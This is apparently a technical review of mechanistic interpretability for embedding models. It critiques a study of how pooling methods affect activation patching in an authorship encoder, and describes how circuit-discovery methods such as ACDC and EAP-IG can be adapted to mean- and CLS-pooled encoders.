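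Mean pooling also can't satisfy the loss. Even if the match had a cosine of 1 and all 256 non-matches had a cosine of 0, the softmax would give the match a probability of only

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 256} \approx 0.03$$

At a temperature of 0.05 it would be almost 1. Kulumba and colleagues write that the loss's part of the gradient is the same for every scoring rule because it depends only on the score values, but those values are on very different scales. Retraining the mean-pooled encoder at 0.05 would show how much of the fourfold gap remains.

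### The argument from gradients

Kulumba and colleagues had a theory about where in the encoder the difference should appear. It starts from the premise that averaging sends the same gradient to every final token vector, which is exactly true for plain mean pooling.

From this they infer that the encoder has no way to strengthen the tokens that matter most, because a comma gets the same signal as a telling word. This doesn't follow, since the gradients stop being equal one layer down. Take a simplified last layer in which each position adds an attention-weighted mix of the incoming vectors to its own, $h_j = x_j + \sum_i A_{ji} x_i$. If $g$ is the gradient at the average and the attention weights stay fixed, the incoming vector at position $i$ receives

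$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \Big(1 + \sum_j A_{ji}\Big)\frac{g}{m}$$

Suppose all six positions of the river sentence put half their attention on "froze" and 0.1 on each of the other five. The vector at "froze" then receives $4g/6$, which is 2.5 times the $1.6g/6$ that every other vector receives. The value matrices, the MLPs and the gradient through the attention weights make real layers even more uneven. Kurita and colleagues' measurements also contradict the inference, because contrastive training increased the influence of informative words in mean-pooled encoders.

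The average can identify the author without the encoder coordinating the whole sequence, contrary to the next step in the theory. If each "the" keeps a component that marks it as "the", averaging the tokens records the frequency of "the", even if the tokens exchange no information. Word frequencies of this kind are the traditional evidence in authorship research.

Mean pooling averages the token vectors after the last layer, so they only have to be right by then. Nothing in the formula rewards an encoder for finishing the compression at layer 10 instead of layer 20. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the compression "must happen at some intermediate layer", as Kulumba and colleagues say, or why it would come earlier under mean pooling than under late interaction, as they predict.

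The paper's account of late interaction is also incomplete. According to the paper, only tokens that win a best-match comparison receive a gradient, so most tokens get none. This is true only of the passage that the scoring rule searches. In the example above, that passage is "lake froze solid", where nothing selects "solid". In the anchor, "river" and "froze" each have their own term in the sum, so both always receive a gradient. Every passage in a batch serves as an anchor in turn during training, so late interaction trains the encoder at nearly every token too.

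They also credit late interaction with preserving word order but, like averaging, it does so only if the encoder writes order into the token vectors. If each word had one fixed vector, both methods would lose word order. With late interaction, shuffling a passage would only change the order in which one adds up the best matches, not their sum.

### The layers that the patching singled out

Kulumba and colleagues report that the prediction held, even though its derivation fails. They started with 148 triplets of passages, with each passage about 130 tokens long. In 50 triplets the non-match shares no authors with the anchor, in another 50 it shares at least one, and in 48 the match comes from a different field. For each encoder, they patched only the triplets it already ranked correctly, which left 115 for mean pooling, 127 for late interaction and 128 for two-token groups.

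Their main measure is rank recovery, the share of triplets in which the match still ranks above the non-match after a patch at a given layer. They call the first layer where it exceeds 0.75 the consolidation point. This was layer 10 for mean pooling, 16 for late interaction and 15 for two-token groups. Mean pooling consolidated about six layers earlier in all three groups of triplets. Kulumba and colleagues consider the sample too small to separate the two interaction rules from each other. The paper counts 23 layers where ModernBERT-base has 22, so its layer 0 is probably the starting vectors.

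The encoder behind the figure of 10 is not the one with a recall of 0.121. It is a variant called "layerwise", which takes a learned mix of the vectors from all layers before averaging over positions. In its simplest form, with learned weights $w_\ell$, the embedding is

$$e = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \sum_\ell w_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

In *HALvest-Contrastive*, Kulumba and colleagues report that this variant did only slightly better than plain mean pooling on validation data, and they dropped it before the final test. Hugging Face hosts the two as separate models. The plain model, *deep-stylometry-modernbert-mean*, has a two-layer projection head according to its model card, though neither paper mentions it. The card's sample code gets one vector per token from the model and then pools them, so the head probably transforms each token vector before averaging.

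The layerwise mix gives layer 10 a direct route to the output, so information there can affect the score without passing through layers 11 to 22. If the signal is ready at an earlier layer in the encoder with the mix than in the encoders without it, the mix is as good an explanation as the averaging.

### What the patch replaced

The paper mentions no position that keeps its old vector after the patch. If the patch replaced every vector, recovery in the late-interaction encoder would be full at every depth, because the encoder, as described, is strictly sequential. But recovery stays at 0.3 to 0.4 in layers 3 to 12 and reaches 0.9 only by layer 20. The anchor keeps its own vectors throughout, but this can't affect the argument because the anchor goes through the encoder separately.

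So the patch must have left something in place, or it was a different operation. The code linked from the model card should show which. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the patch. Its methods section describes restoring good information in a run that lacks it. But according to its theory section, early patches should "destroy" the signal, and its results section refers to "corrupting" layers, which fits patching from the wrong passage into the right passage's run.

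The definition of rank recovery doesn't resolve this. It compares a patched score for the match with a patched score for the non-match, but the procedure produces only one patched score per triplet. Suppose the match scores 0.8 and the non-match 0.5. If the patched score replaces the non-match's 0.5, a patch that does nothing leaves the ranking correct and counts as a success, while a perfect patch raises the non-match to 0.8 and produces a tie. If the patched score is instead compared with the original 0.5, the perfect patch succeeds and the patch that does nothing produces a tie. Neither version gives a curve that rises with depth when the patch is complete and the encoder is sequential.

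In the layerwise encoder, averaging across layers could make the score climb with patch depth even if no layer consolidated information. If a patch inserts the wrong passage's vectors at all positions in the right passage's run, only the layers before the patch keep the right vectors. With equal weights on all 23 layers, a patch at layer 2 leaves 2/23 of the mix intact, while a patch at layer 20 leaves 20/23. If the learned weights were largest around layers 9 to 13, the curve would be steepest there, as the published one is. Anyone with the layerwise checkpoint could check this by comparing its weights with the curve. This explanation would not apply to late interaction, which doesn't mix layers, so the two curves may have risen for different reasons.

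### Comparing a sum with a single cosine

Kulumba and colleagues also measured the absolute change in score from patching each layer. The score changed most with late interaction, 10 to 20 per cent less with two-token groups, and about a tenth as much with the layerwise encoder. They conclude that averaging compresses the text so heavily that restoring one layer hardly changes the score.

The comparison of raw scores mostly reflects how many terms each score has. A single cosine can't exceed 1, whereas late interaction can reach 130 over 130 tokens, or 65 over 65 two-token groups. If the score over 130 tokens moves by 6.5, its average best match moves by 0.05. A tenth of that 6.5 is 0.65, an enormous change for a single cosine. Per cosine, the layerwise encoder is therefore about 13 times as sensitive as late interaction over individual tokens, and the two-token groups are also more sensitive.

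### How the curves changed during training

Kulumba and colleagues repeated the patching at eight points in training, from the start to the final encoder. In the layerwise encoder, recovery was at first concentrated in the uppermost layers. As training continued, the point where the curve rises moved down to layer 15 by step 3,000, layer 13 by step 10,000 and layer 9 at the end. They think training refines the layers next to the score first and gradually brings lower ones into use.

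With late interaction, recovery spiked at layers 5 to 10 at step 1,500. By step 5,000, the spike had disappeared and recovery was concentrated at layer 19 and above. One suggested explanation is that the encoder began by matching identical words, which takes little processing, and stopped when this no longer separated the harder passages. Two-token groups showed no early spike but ended with a hump at layers 10 to 15.

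These curves show percentage recovery on at most 50 triplets with entirely different authors. Kulumba and colleagues warn that this measure becomes unstable when the match and the non-match have similar scores. If the scores differ by 0.02 and a patch moves the score by 0.1, recovery is 500 per cent, and a few such triplets can dominate the average. This should happen most often early in training, when an encoder barely separates the two passages, so the spike at step 1,500 may be partly an artefact. One could easily test their explanation by removing words that the two passages share and checking whether the spike disappears.

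If the curves do track consolidation, they weaken the idea that the scoring rule fixes the depth at which it happens. At step 3,000, the layerwise encoder's curve rose at layer 15, about where the late-interaction encoder's curve rose at the end of training. The layer where a curve rises depends on how far training has progressed, and each encoder trained for only one pass through the data.

### CLS and mean pooling on one backbone

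The study compares one vector per passage with many and includes no encoder with CLS pooling, so even a flawless version would not show how a CLS-pooled encoder differs from a mean-pooled one.

Studies that compare CLS and mean pooling on the same backbone tend to measure accuracy and usually find small differences, as Reimers and Gurevych did with Sentence-BERT. *EASE* (2022), a paper on contrastive training with named entities, tested both in a multilingual setting. SimCSE's rank correlation with human similarity ratings (times 100) was 72.0 with CLS and 72.1 with mean pooling, while the paper's own method scored 73.4 and 73.8. *Sentence Representation Learning with Generative Objective rather than Contrastive Objective* (2022) reports that CLS scored slightly higher than mean pooling on the STS benchmark (79.3 against 78.3) and slightly lower on another similarity test (65.4 against 65.7).

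A much larger difference appears in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), which placed a new trainable CLS token in front of the input of Llama-3.2-3B, a text-generating model. On two classification tasks, mean pooling reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.864 and 0.851, compared with 0.301 and 0.000 for the CLS token. The paper attributes this to the limited training budget. The causal mask is a simpler explanation, because it prevents a token at the front from attending to anything after it. The token's final vector is therefore the same for every text, and a classifier that reads it will give every text the same answer, however long the model is trained with the mask in place.

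The choice of readout can also change what researchers conclude about the same model's layers. *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) examined why two earlier studies disagreed about how similar a multilingual model's sentence representations are across languages. One had used CLS vectors and found a pattern of divergence, while the other had used averages and a different similarity measure. The pattern appeared only when CLS vectors were combined with the first study's measure, and averaging the tokens instead removed it. The paper compared hidden vectors without intervening on the model, so it doesn't show which of them the model relies on.

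There is little causal evidence on other mean-pooled encoders. Parry and colleagues patched a bi-encoder but did not name it, so its pooling method is uncertain. The MiniLM bi-encoder in the study of gendered wording may be relevant because some MiniLM embedding models use mean pooling, but it differs from the other four models in more than its pooling method.

A controlled test would train ModernBERT-base on the same data with each readout, over several random seeds, and take both embeddings from the last layer only. Both scores would then be single cosines, so one temperature would suit both and changes in score would be directly comparable. Each patch would have to replace only part of the run, such as one layer's attention outputs.

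The gradient argument gives no clear prediction for such a test. CLS pooling compresses the text into one vector, which should force early consolidation according to Kulumba and colleagues. But it also sends the whole gradient to a single position, and they expect such sparse gradients to allow late consolidation. The signal arrives late in TAS-B, but we can't tell whether CLS pooling is the reason without an otherwise identical model that uses mean pooling.

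## Defining the output of a circuit in an embedding model

The studies of TAS-B patched 72 heads one at a time. A full circuit search also tests the connections between components, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Researchers have automated this search for language models, whose output is a score for every word in the vocabulary. To use the same algorithms on an encoder, they have to reduce the embedding to a single number and decide which point in the network to treat as the output.

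### From a vector to a number

Let $e$ be the embedding of the text under study and $f$ the embedding of a partner text. The simplest number is their similarity, as in the river example with the query "ice on the water":

$$s = \cos(e, f)$$

Search engines use cosine similarity to the partner text, but this measure misses any change that leaves the angle to the partner the same. Suppose the partner's embedding is $(1, 0, 0)$, the clean text's is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the corrupted text's is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Both texts have a similarity of 0.6 to the partner, although their cosine with each other is only 0.36. Recovery then has a denominator of zero, so a circuit search has no difference to trace. A single similarity also rises when a patch moves the text closer to all other texts, a change that has little to do with ice.

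A difference of two similarities removes part of that problem:

$$s = \cos(e, f_+) - \cos(e, f_-) = \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert} \cdot \left(\frac{f_+}{\lVert f_+ \rVert} - \frac{f_-}{\lVert f_- \rVert}\right)$$

For the river sentence, $f_+$ could be "ice on the water" and $f_-$ "water over the banks". The difference between the text's similarities to $f_+$ and $f_-$ is the closest equivalent of the difference between two words' scores, which Zhang and Nanda recommend for language models, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. The difference stays the same when both similarities rise equally, so it misses a head that only makes the text more recognisably about rivers. It can also rise because the text moved away from $f_-$ without getting closer to $f_+$, so the two similarities should also be recorded separately.

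The third option is a projection on a chosen direction $d$ of length 1:

$$s = e \cdot d$$

The direction $d$ could be the average difference between clean and corrupted embeddings over many pairs, or the weights of a probe. Under mean pooling, the projection splits exactly into one term per position, $h_i \cdot d / n$, which makes it the easiest of the three to analyse. But the projection depends on the embedding's length, so a patch that doubles the length of $e$ without changing its direction doubles the projection and leaves every cosine the same. The projection also misses all changes at right angles to $d$, and a probe's direction may hold information that barely affects similarity scores.

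### Why the partner stays fixed

In most bi-encoders, both texts go through the same network, so a careless patch changes both embeddings. If the patch moves $e$ by $\delta$ and $f$ by $\varepsilon$, the dot product changes by

$$\delta \cdot f + e \cdot \varepsilon + \delta \cdot \varepsilon$$

Only $\delta \cdot f$ describes the text under study. Suppose $e$ and $f$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and a patch adds a third unit vector, orthogonal to both, to each of them. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5, although the patch added nothing that relates one text to the other. If the patch changes only $e$, the cosine stays at 0.

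The stored activations also come from a different text, with different words at each position, so inserting them into the partner's run would have no clear meaning. The solution is to embed the partner once with the unmodified model and treat the result as a constant, including when computing gradients. Chen and colleagues did this with the query in TAS-B. Search engines similarly embed their documents in advance.

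### ACDC removes one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces the algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs and the edges are the connections between them. It removes an edge by giving the receiving component the sender's output from a run on a corrupted input.

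The search starts with the complete graph $G$ and works backwards from the output node. At each node, it removes one incoming edge, runs the model and measures how far the output has moved from that of the full model. Write $H$ for the current circuit, $H'$ for the circuit without the edge, and $D$ for the distance between outputs. The removal becomes permanent if

$$D(G, H') - D(G, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise the edge goes back in. After testing all edges into a node, ACDC moves on to the next node back.

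For language models, $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions over the next word. An embedding defines no such distribution, so $D$ can instead be the absolute difference in any of the three numbers above. One can also keep the KL divergence by turning similarities into probabilities, as contrastive training does, with a softmax at the training temperature over the embedding's similarities to a fixed list of candidate texts. This uses much more of the embedding than its similarity to a single partner does.

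On a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. But the circuit can depend on the order in which ACDC tests edges. Heads in the same layer have no natural order, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that renumbering them changes the circuit but has little effect on its quality. In *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about five hours for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, compared with less than ten seconds for the gradient methods below.

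### Edge attribution patching estimates all connections at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced as a search algorithm, replaces these separate runs with a linear estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

$$\Delta s \approx (z_u' - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v s$$

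Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the sender's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and $\nabla_v s$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the receiver's input in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the formula for every edge. The researcher then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

In an encoder, the backward pass starts with $\partial s/\partial e$ and continues through the readout to the final vectors, as in training.

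EAP's scores can be poor estimates of the true effects of patching. Syed and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between the two in a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP still matched manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of their three tasks. They recommend running EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

EAP gives every edge a score of zero when the metric's gradient at the clean run is zero. This rules out the KL divergence from the clean output, which has its minimum there. It also rules out the cosine between $e$ and the text's own clean embedding, even though that cosine detects any change in direction, because it is at its maximum of 1 in the clean run.

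EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), by Hanna and colleagues, avoids this by averaging gradients over inputs between the two texts:

$$\Delta s \approx (z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v s\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the starting vectors of the clean and corrupted texts. With "froze" and "flooded", four of the five usual steps use a vector that is partly one word and partly the other. Hanna and colleagues found $m = 5$ sufficient, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses that setting.

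Comparisons of ACDC and EAP-IG contradict each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on GPT-2 small in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where EAP-IG recovered 1.00 and ACDC 0.21. They fixed the number of components instead of edges, which they think put ACDC at a disadvantage. How edges are selected also matters. Keeping the top $k$ can leave disconnected edges, so Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search and then deleted components with no remaining inputs or outputs.

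These algorithms assume that a component's input is the sum of earlier outputs. In BERT, this is true only if one freezes the divisors of its normalisations, which the search can do using their values from the clean run. The final test of the circuit should then rebuild each component's input from the chosen clean and corrupted outputs and recompute the normalisations.

### Where the search starts

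Under CLS pooling, the output node is the final vector at position 0. In the earlier example with 6 layers, 12 heads per layer and 10 tokens, 78 edges lead into it from the heads and MLPs at position 0. The search runs backwards from those edges.

Under mean pooling, the output is an average node with ten incoming edges, each carrying one final vector divided by ten. From each final vector, the search continues to the 78 heads and MLPs at that position.

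Edges between positions run through attention heads. The position-aware version of EAP by Haklay and colleagues gives a head three edges for every pair of positions, one each for the query, the key and the value. The value edge from position $j$ to position $i$ has the simplest score:

$$\Delta s \approx A_{ij}\, W_O\,(v_j' - v_j) \cdot \nabla_{o_i} s$$

For queries and keys, one first recomputes the attention weights with the corrupted vector. With ten tokens, each head has 165 edges in a text generator with a causal mask and 300 in a bidirectional encoder. In the last layer under CLS pooling, only the 30 edges that end at position 0 can affect the output.

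### When two positions cancel

Many studies give each edge one score for the whole text. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), for instance, adds up an edge's attributions over all positions before averaging over examples. Using a single score per edge is risky when the model uses mean pooling.

In a hypothetical example, a text has two tokens and the output is measured as its projection on $d$. Compared with the corrupted run, one head adds 0.4 along $d$ at the first position and −0.4 at the second, and no later component uses the head's output. Mean pooling halves these contributions to 0.2 and −0.2, so they cancel.

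| Score | First position | Second position | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the final vector | +0.4 | −0.4 | |
| Effect on the embedding, by position | +0.2 | −0.2 | |
| Sum of effects | | | 0 |
| Sum of absolute effects | | | 0.4 |

A search that merges positions would drop this head. A position-specific search with a threshold of 0.1 would keep both edges, because removing either alone changes the score by 0.2.

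Corrupting the head at both positions leaves the projection unchanged, so a circuit that only has to reproduce the projection doesn't need the head. By that standard, the position-specific circuit is larger than necessary. But the head may be doing something systematic, such as marking the subject in one direction and the verb in the opposite one, and in a text with two subjects and one verb the effects would no longer cancel. A large sum of absolute effects next to a small ordinary sum is a reason to examine the positions separately.

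Direct effects can't cancel in this way under CLS pooling, because all direct paths are at one position. Indirect effects can cancel under either readout. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges in GPT-2 small, where the output is also at a single position, with and without cancellation between positions. The two rankings differed in 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, compared with only 3.9 per cent for rankings made with the same method on different samples of the data.

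They also warn of the opposite error, that merging favours edges with a tiny effect at many positions over those with a large effect at one. If one head has an effect of 0.3 at "froze" and another has 0.005 at each of 100 positions, their merged scores are 0.3 and 0.5. For a mean-pooled encoder, however, it may be right to rank the second head higher. Averaging preserves what all positions share, so a sentence-level signal may well consist of many small effects.

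### Texts of different lengths

The clean and corrupted texts in a pair need the same number of tokens. If the tokenizer splits "flooded" into two tokens but keeps "froze" as one, every later word moves by one position, as happened with the misplaced filler in TAS-B. With mean pooling, the extra token would also reduce every token's weight from 1/6 to 1/7. The safest solution is to discard pairs with unequal token counts. CircuitKIT, the toolkit that Seth and colleagues describe, does this by default, and it kept 265 of 334 pairs in one of their case studies.

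If one pair is longer than another, position 3 doesn't mean the same thing in both. Haklay and colleagues handle this by dividing every text into labelled spans. For example, "The river froze overnight" and "Lake Erie froze by noon" both have a subject, a verb and a time phrase, surrounded by special tokens. The researchers add up an edge's scores within each span, then average the results over the texts. A language model can label the spans. When it was also given information about which tokens affected the output most, the circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

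Their spans must be unbroken and in the same order in every text, so that edges between them always point forwards. An encoder's attention runs in both directions, so a group could also be made of scattered tokens, as in the six token classes of the TAS-B studies. Opposite effects within a group can still cancel. Under mean pooling, a group of four tokens has twice the weight of a group of two, so both the total effect and the average effect per token are worth reporting.

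Long and short texts may not share a circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored every edge of a two-billion-parameter language model separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. The edge rankings fell into about five groups. Addition in a text generator is very different from sentence similarity, but the same check is easy to run on an encoder before combining short and long texts.

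### Thresholds and unstable ratios

Under mean pooling, a fixed threshold can make ACDC discard a head's contribution in a long text but keep the same contribution in a short one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 along $d$ at every position. In a text of 10 tokens, each position contributes 0.1 to the projection, so with $\tau = 0.05$ ACDC keeps all ten edges. In a text of 100 tokens, each position contributes only 0.01. ACDC limits the loss from each removal but not the total loss, so it removes all 100 edges one at a time and loses the entire 1.0.

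Dividing the threshold by $n$ would fix this example. Testing a whole group of positions at once also works, as does stopping when the total loss reaches a limit. Another approach is to set the threshold relative to the other effects. In Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, an automatic form of path patching includes a head with effect $x$ if

$$|x| - |\bar{x}| > K \cdot \mathrm{SD}$$

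where $\bar{x}$ and SD are the mean and standard deviation of all effects and $K$ is between 1 and 2.5. Dividing every effect by $n$ leaves this rule's decisions unchanged. Andersen and colleagues also require at least one effect above a fixed minimum, between 0.001 and 0.02, and that part would again penalise long texts.

As in the authorship study, pairs whose clean and corrupted texts score nearly alike can dominate an average of recoveries. Suppose two pairs have score differences of 0.40 and 0.01, and a patch raises the score by 0.10 in the first and 0.02 in the second. The recoveries are 0.25 and 2.00, which average 1.13. Dividing the total change by the total difference gives 0.12/0.41, or 0.29, which describes the data much better. CircuitKIT marks a ratio as invalid if the difference is close to zero or has the wrong sign. Researchers should set the minimum difference before seeing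 any results and report how many pairs it excludes, since the remaining pairs may be unusual.

### Testing the finished circuit

A circuit is faithful if the model behaves the same when everything outside the circuit takes corrupted values. Hanna and colleagues run the clean text with those corrupted values and calculate recovery, using the circuit's score in place of the patched score. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges and a recovery of at least 0.85. They also found that a circuit can share many components with a known circuit without being faithful, so measuring overlap can't replace this test.

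For an embedding, one number isn't enough, because a circuit could restore the similarity to "ice on the water" and still produce a vector that points somewhere else. A second measure compares the whole pooled vector. Let $\hat e$, $\hat e'$ and $\hat e_C$ be the clean, corrupted and circuit embeddings, each scaled to length 1:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat e_C - \hat e \rVert}{\lVert \hat e' - \hat e \rVert}$$

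A value of 1 means the circuit's embedding points the same way as the full model's, and 0 means it is as far from the full model's embedding as the corrupted embedding is. It is reasonable to expect a circuit to match the full model's direction, because the corrupted activations still contain whatever the two texts have in common.

The last check is whether the circuit preserves the search ranking. If the text is a query, this means searching a collection with the circuit's embedding $e_C$ instead of the full model's embedding $e$ and comparing the top ten results. If the text is a document, it means replacing the document's vector in the index and checking whether its rank changes for a set of queries. A small error in the vector may reorder documents with similar scores, while a large error may change nothing if no other document has a similar score.

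All these results depend on which values replace those outside the circuit. For one GPT-2 small circuit, Seth and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 1.00 with corrupted values and 0.22 with zeros. Zeros could be especially misleading in a mean-pooled encoder, where they change the final vectors at every position.

### A procedure for CLS pooling

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in one respect and have equal token counts. Set some pairs aside for the final test.
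2. Embed the partner texts with the unmodified model and store the vectors. A difference of two similarities is a good default score.
3. Run both texts of each pair, and discard pairs whose scores differ by less than the minimum.
4. Make the final vector at position 0 the output node. Delete the last layer's queries, head outputs and MLP outputs at all other positions, but keep their keys and values.
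5. Score all remaining edges with EAP-IG, separately for each position or token group. Discard the weakest.
6. Run ACDC on what is left, backwards from position 0. Repeat it with the heads in a different order to see which edges survive.
7. On the pairs set aside, measure the circuit's faithfulness on the score, the CLS vector and the ranking. Compare it with random circuits of the same size.

### A procedure for mean pooling

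1. Prepare the pairs, partners and scores in the same way, and check that the padding mask is identical in both runs.
2. Make the average the output node, with an edge of weight $1/n$ from every non-padding position, including CLS and SEP. Keep the last layer at all positions.
3. Choose a direction $d$ and split the difference in projection between the clean and corrupted texts by position. This shows how widely the encoder has spread the signal by the final layer.
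4. Score the edges with EAP-IG by position. For each head and MLP, record the ordinary sum over positions and the sum of absolute values.
5. Group the positions by token role, and examine any component whose two sums differ greatly before merging its positions.
6. Run ACDC on groups of positions, with a limit on the total loss as well as on each step. Repeat the search separately for short and long texts.
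7. Put the circuit's final vectors through the average, and measure faithfulness on the score, the pooled vector and the ranking with the pairs set aside, again in comparison with random circuits.

### What current software supports

CircuitKIT offers thirteen search algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. It loads models through TransformerLens, a library that gives access to a model's internal activations. Seth and colleagues name only text-generating model families, such as GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and their paper doesn't mention encoders or pooled outputs. Some of CircuitKIT's built-in data checks also assume next-word prediction, such as testing whether the answer is a single token.

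Users can supply their own data loader and scoring function, and one such module took about fifty lines of code. A scoring function could in principle pool the final vectors and compare them with a stored partner, if the library can load the encoder and return those vectors. The library also includes the position-aware version of EAP, but the developers have tested it on only one GPT-2 task. Extending such tools to a new architecture can take substantial work. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* left another search method out of one test because that method's official code doesn't support models without MLPs.

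Parry and colleagues' package, *MechIR*, supports bi-encoders and several kinds of pooling, but in their published experiments they patch individual heads instead of searching for a circuit.

Two searches of arXiv, current to October 2026, found no study that runs automated circuit discovery on a sentence-embedding encoder. The searches relied on titles and excerpts, so they may have missed one. The closest work in their results and the retrieval literature is the patching of TAS-B and the path patching of the cross-encoder, where researchers chose which components to follow at each stage.
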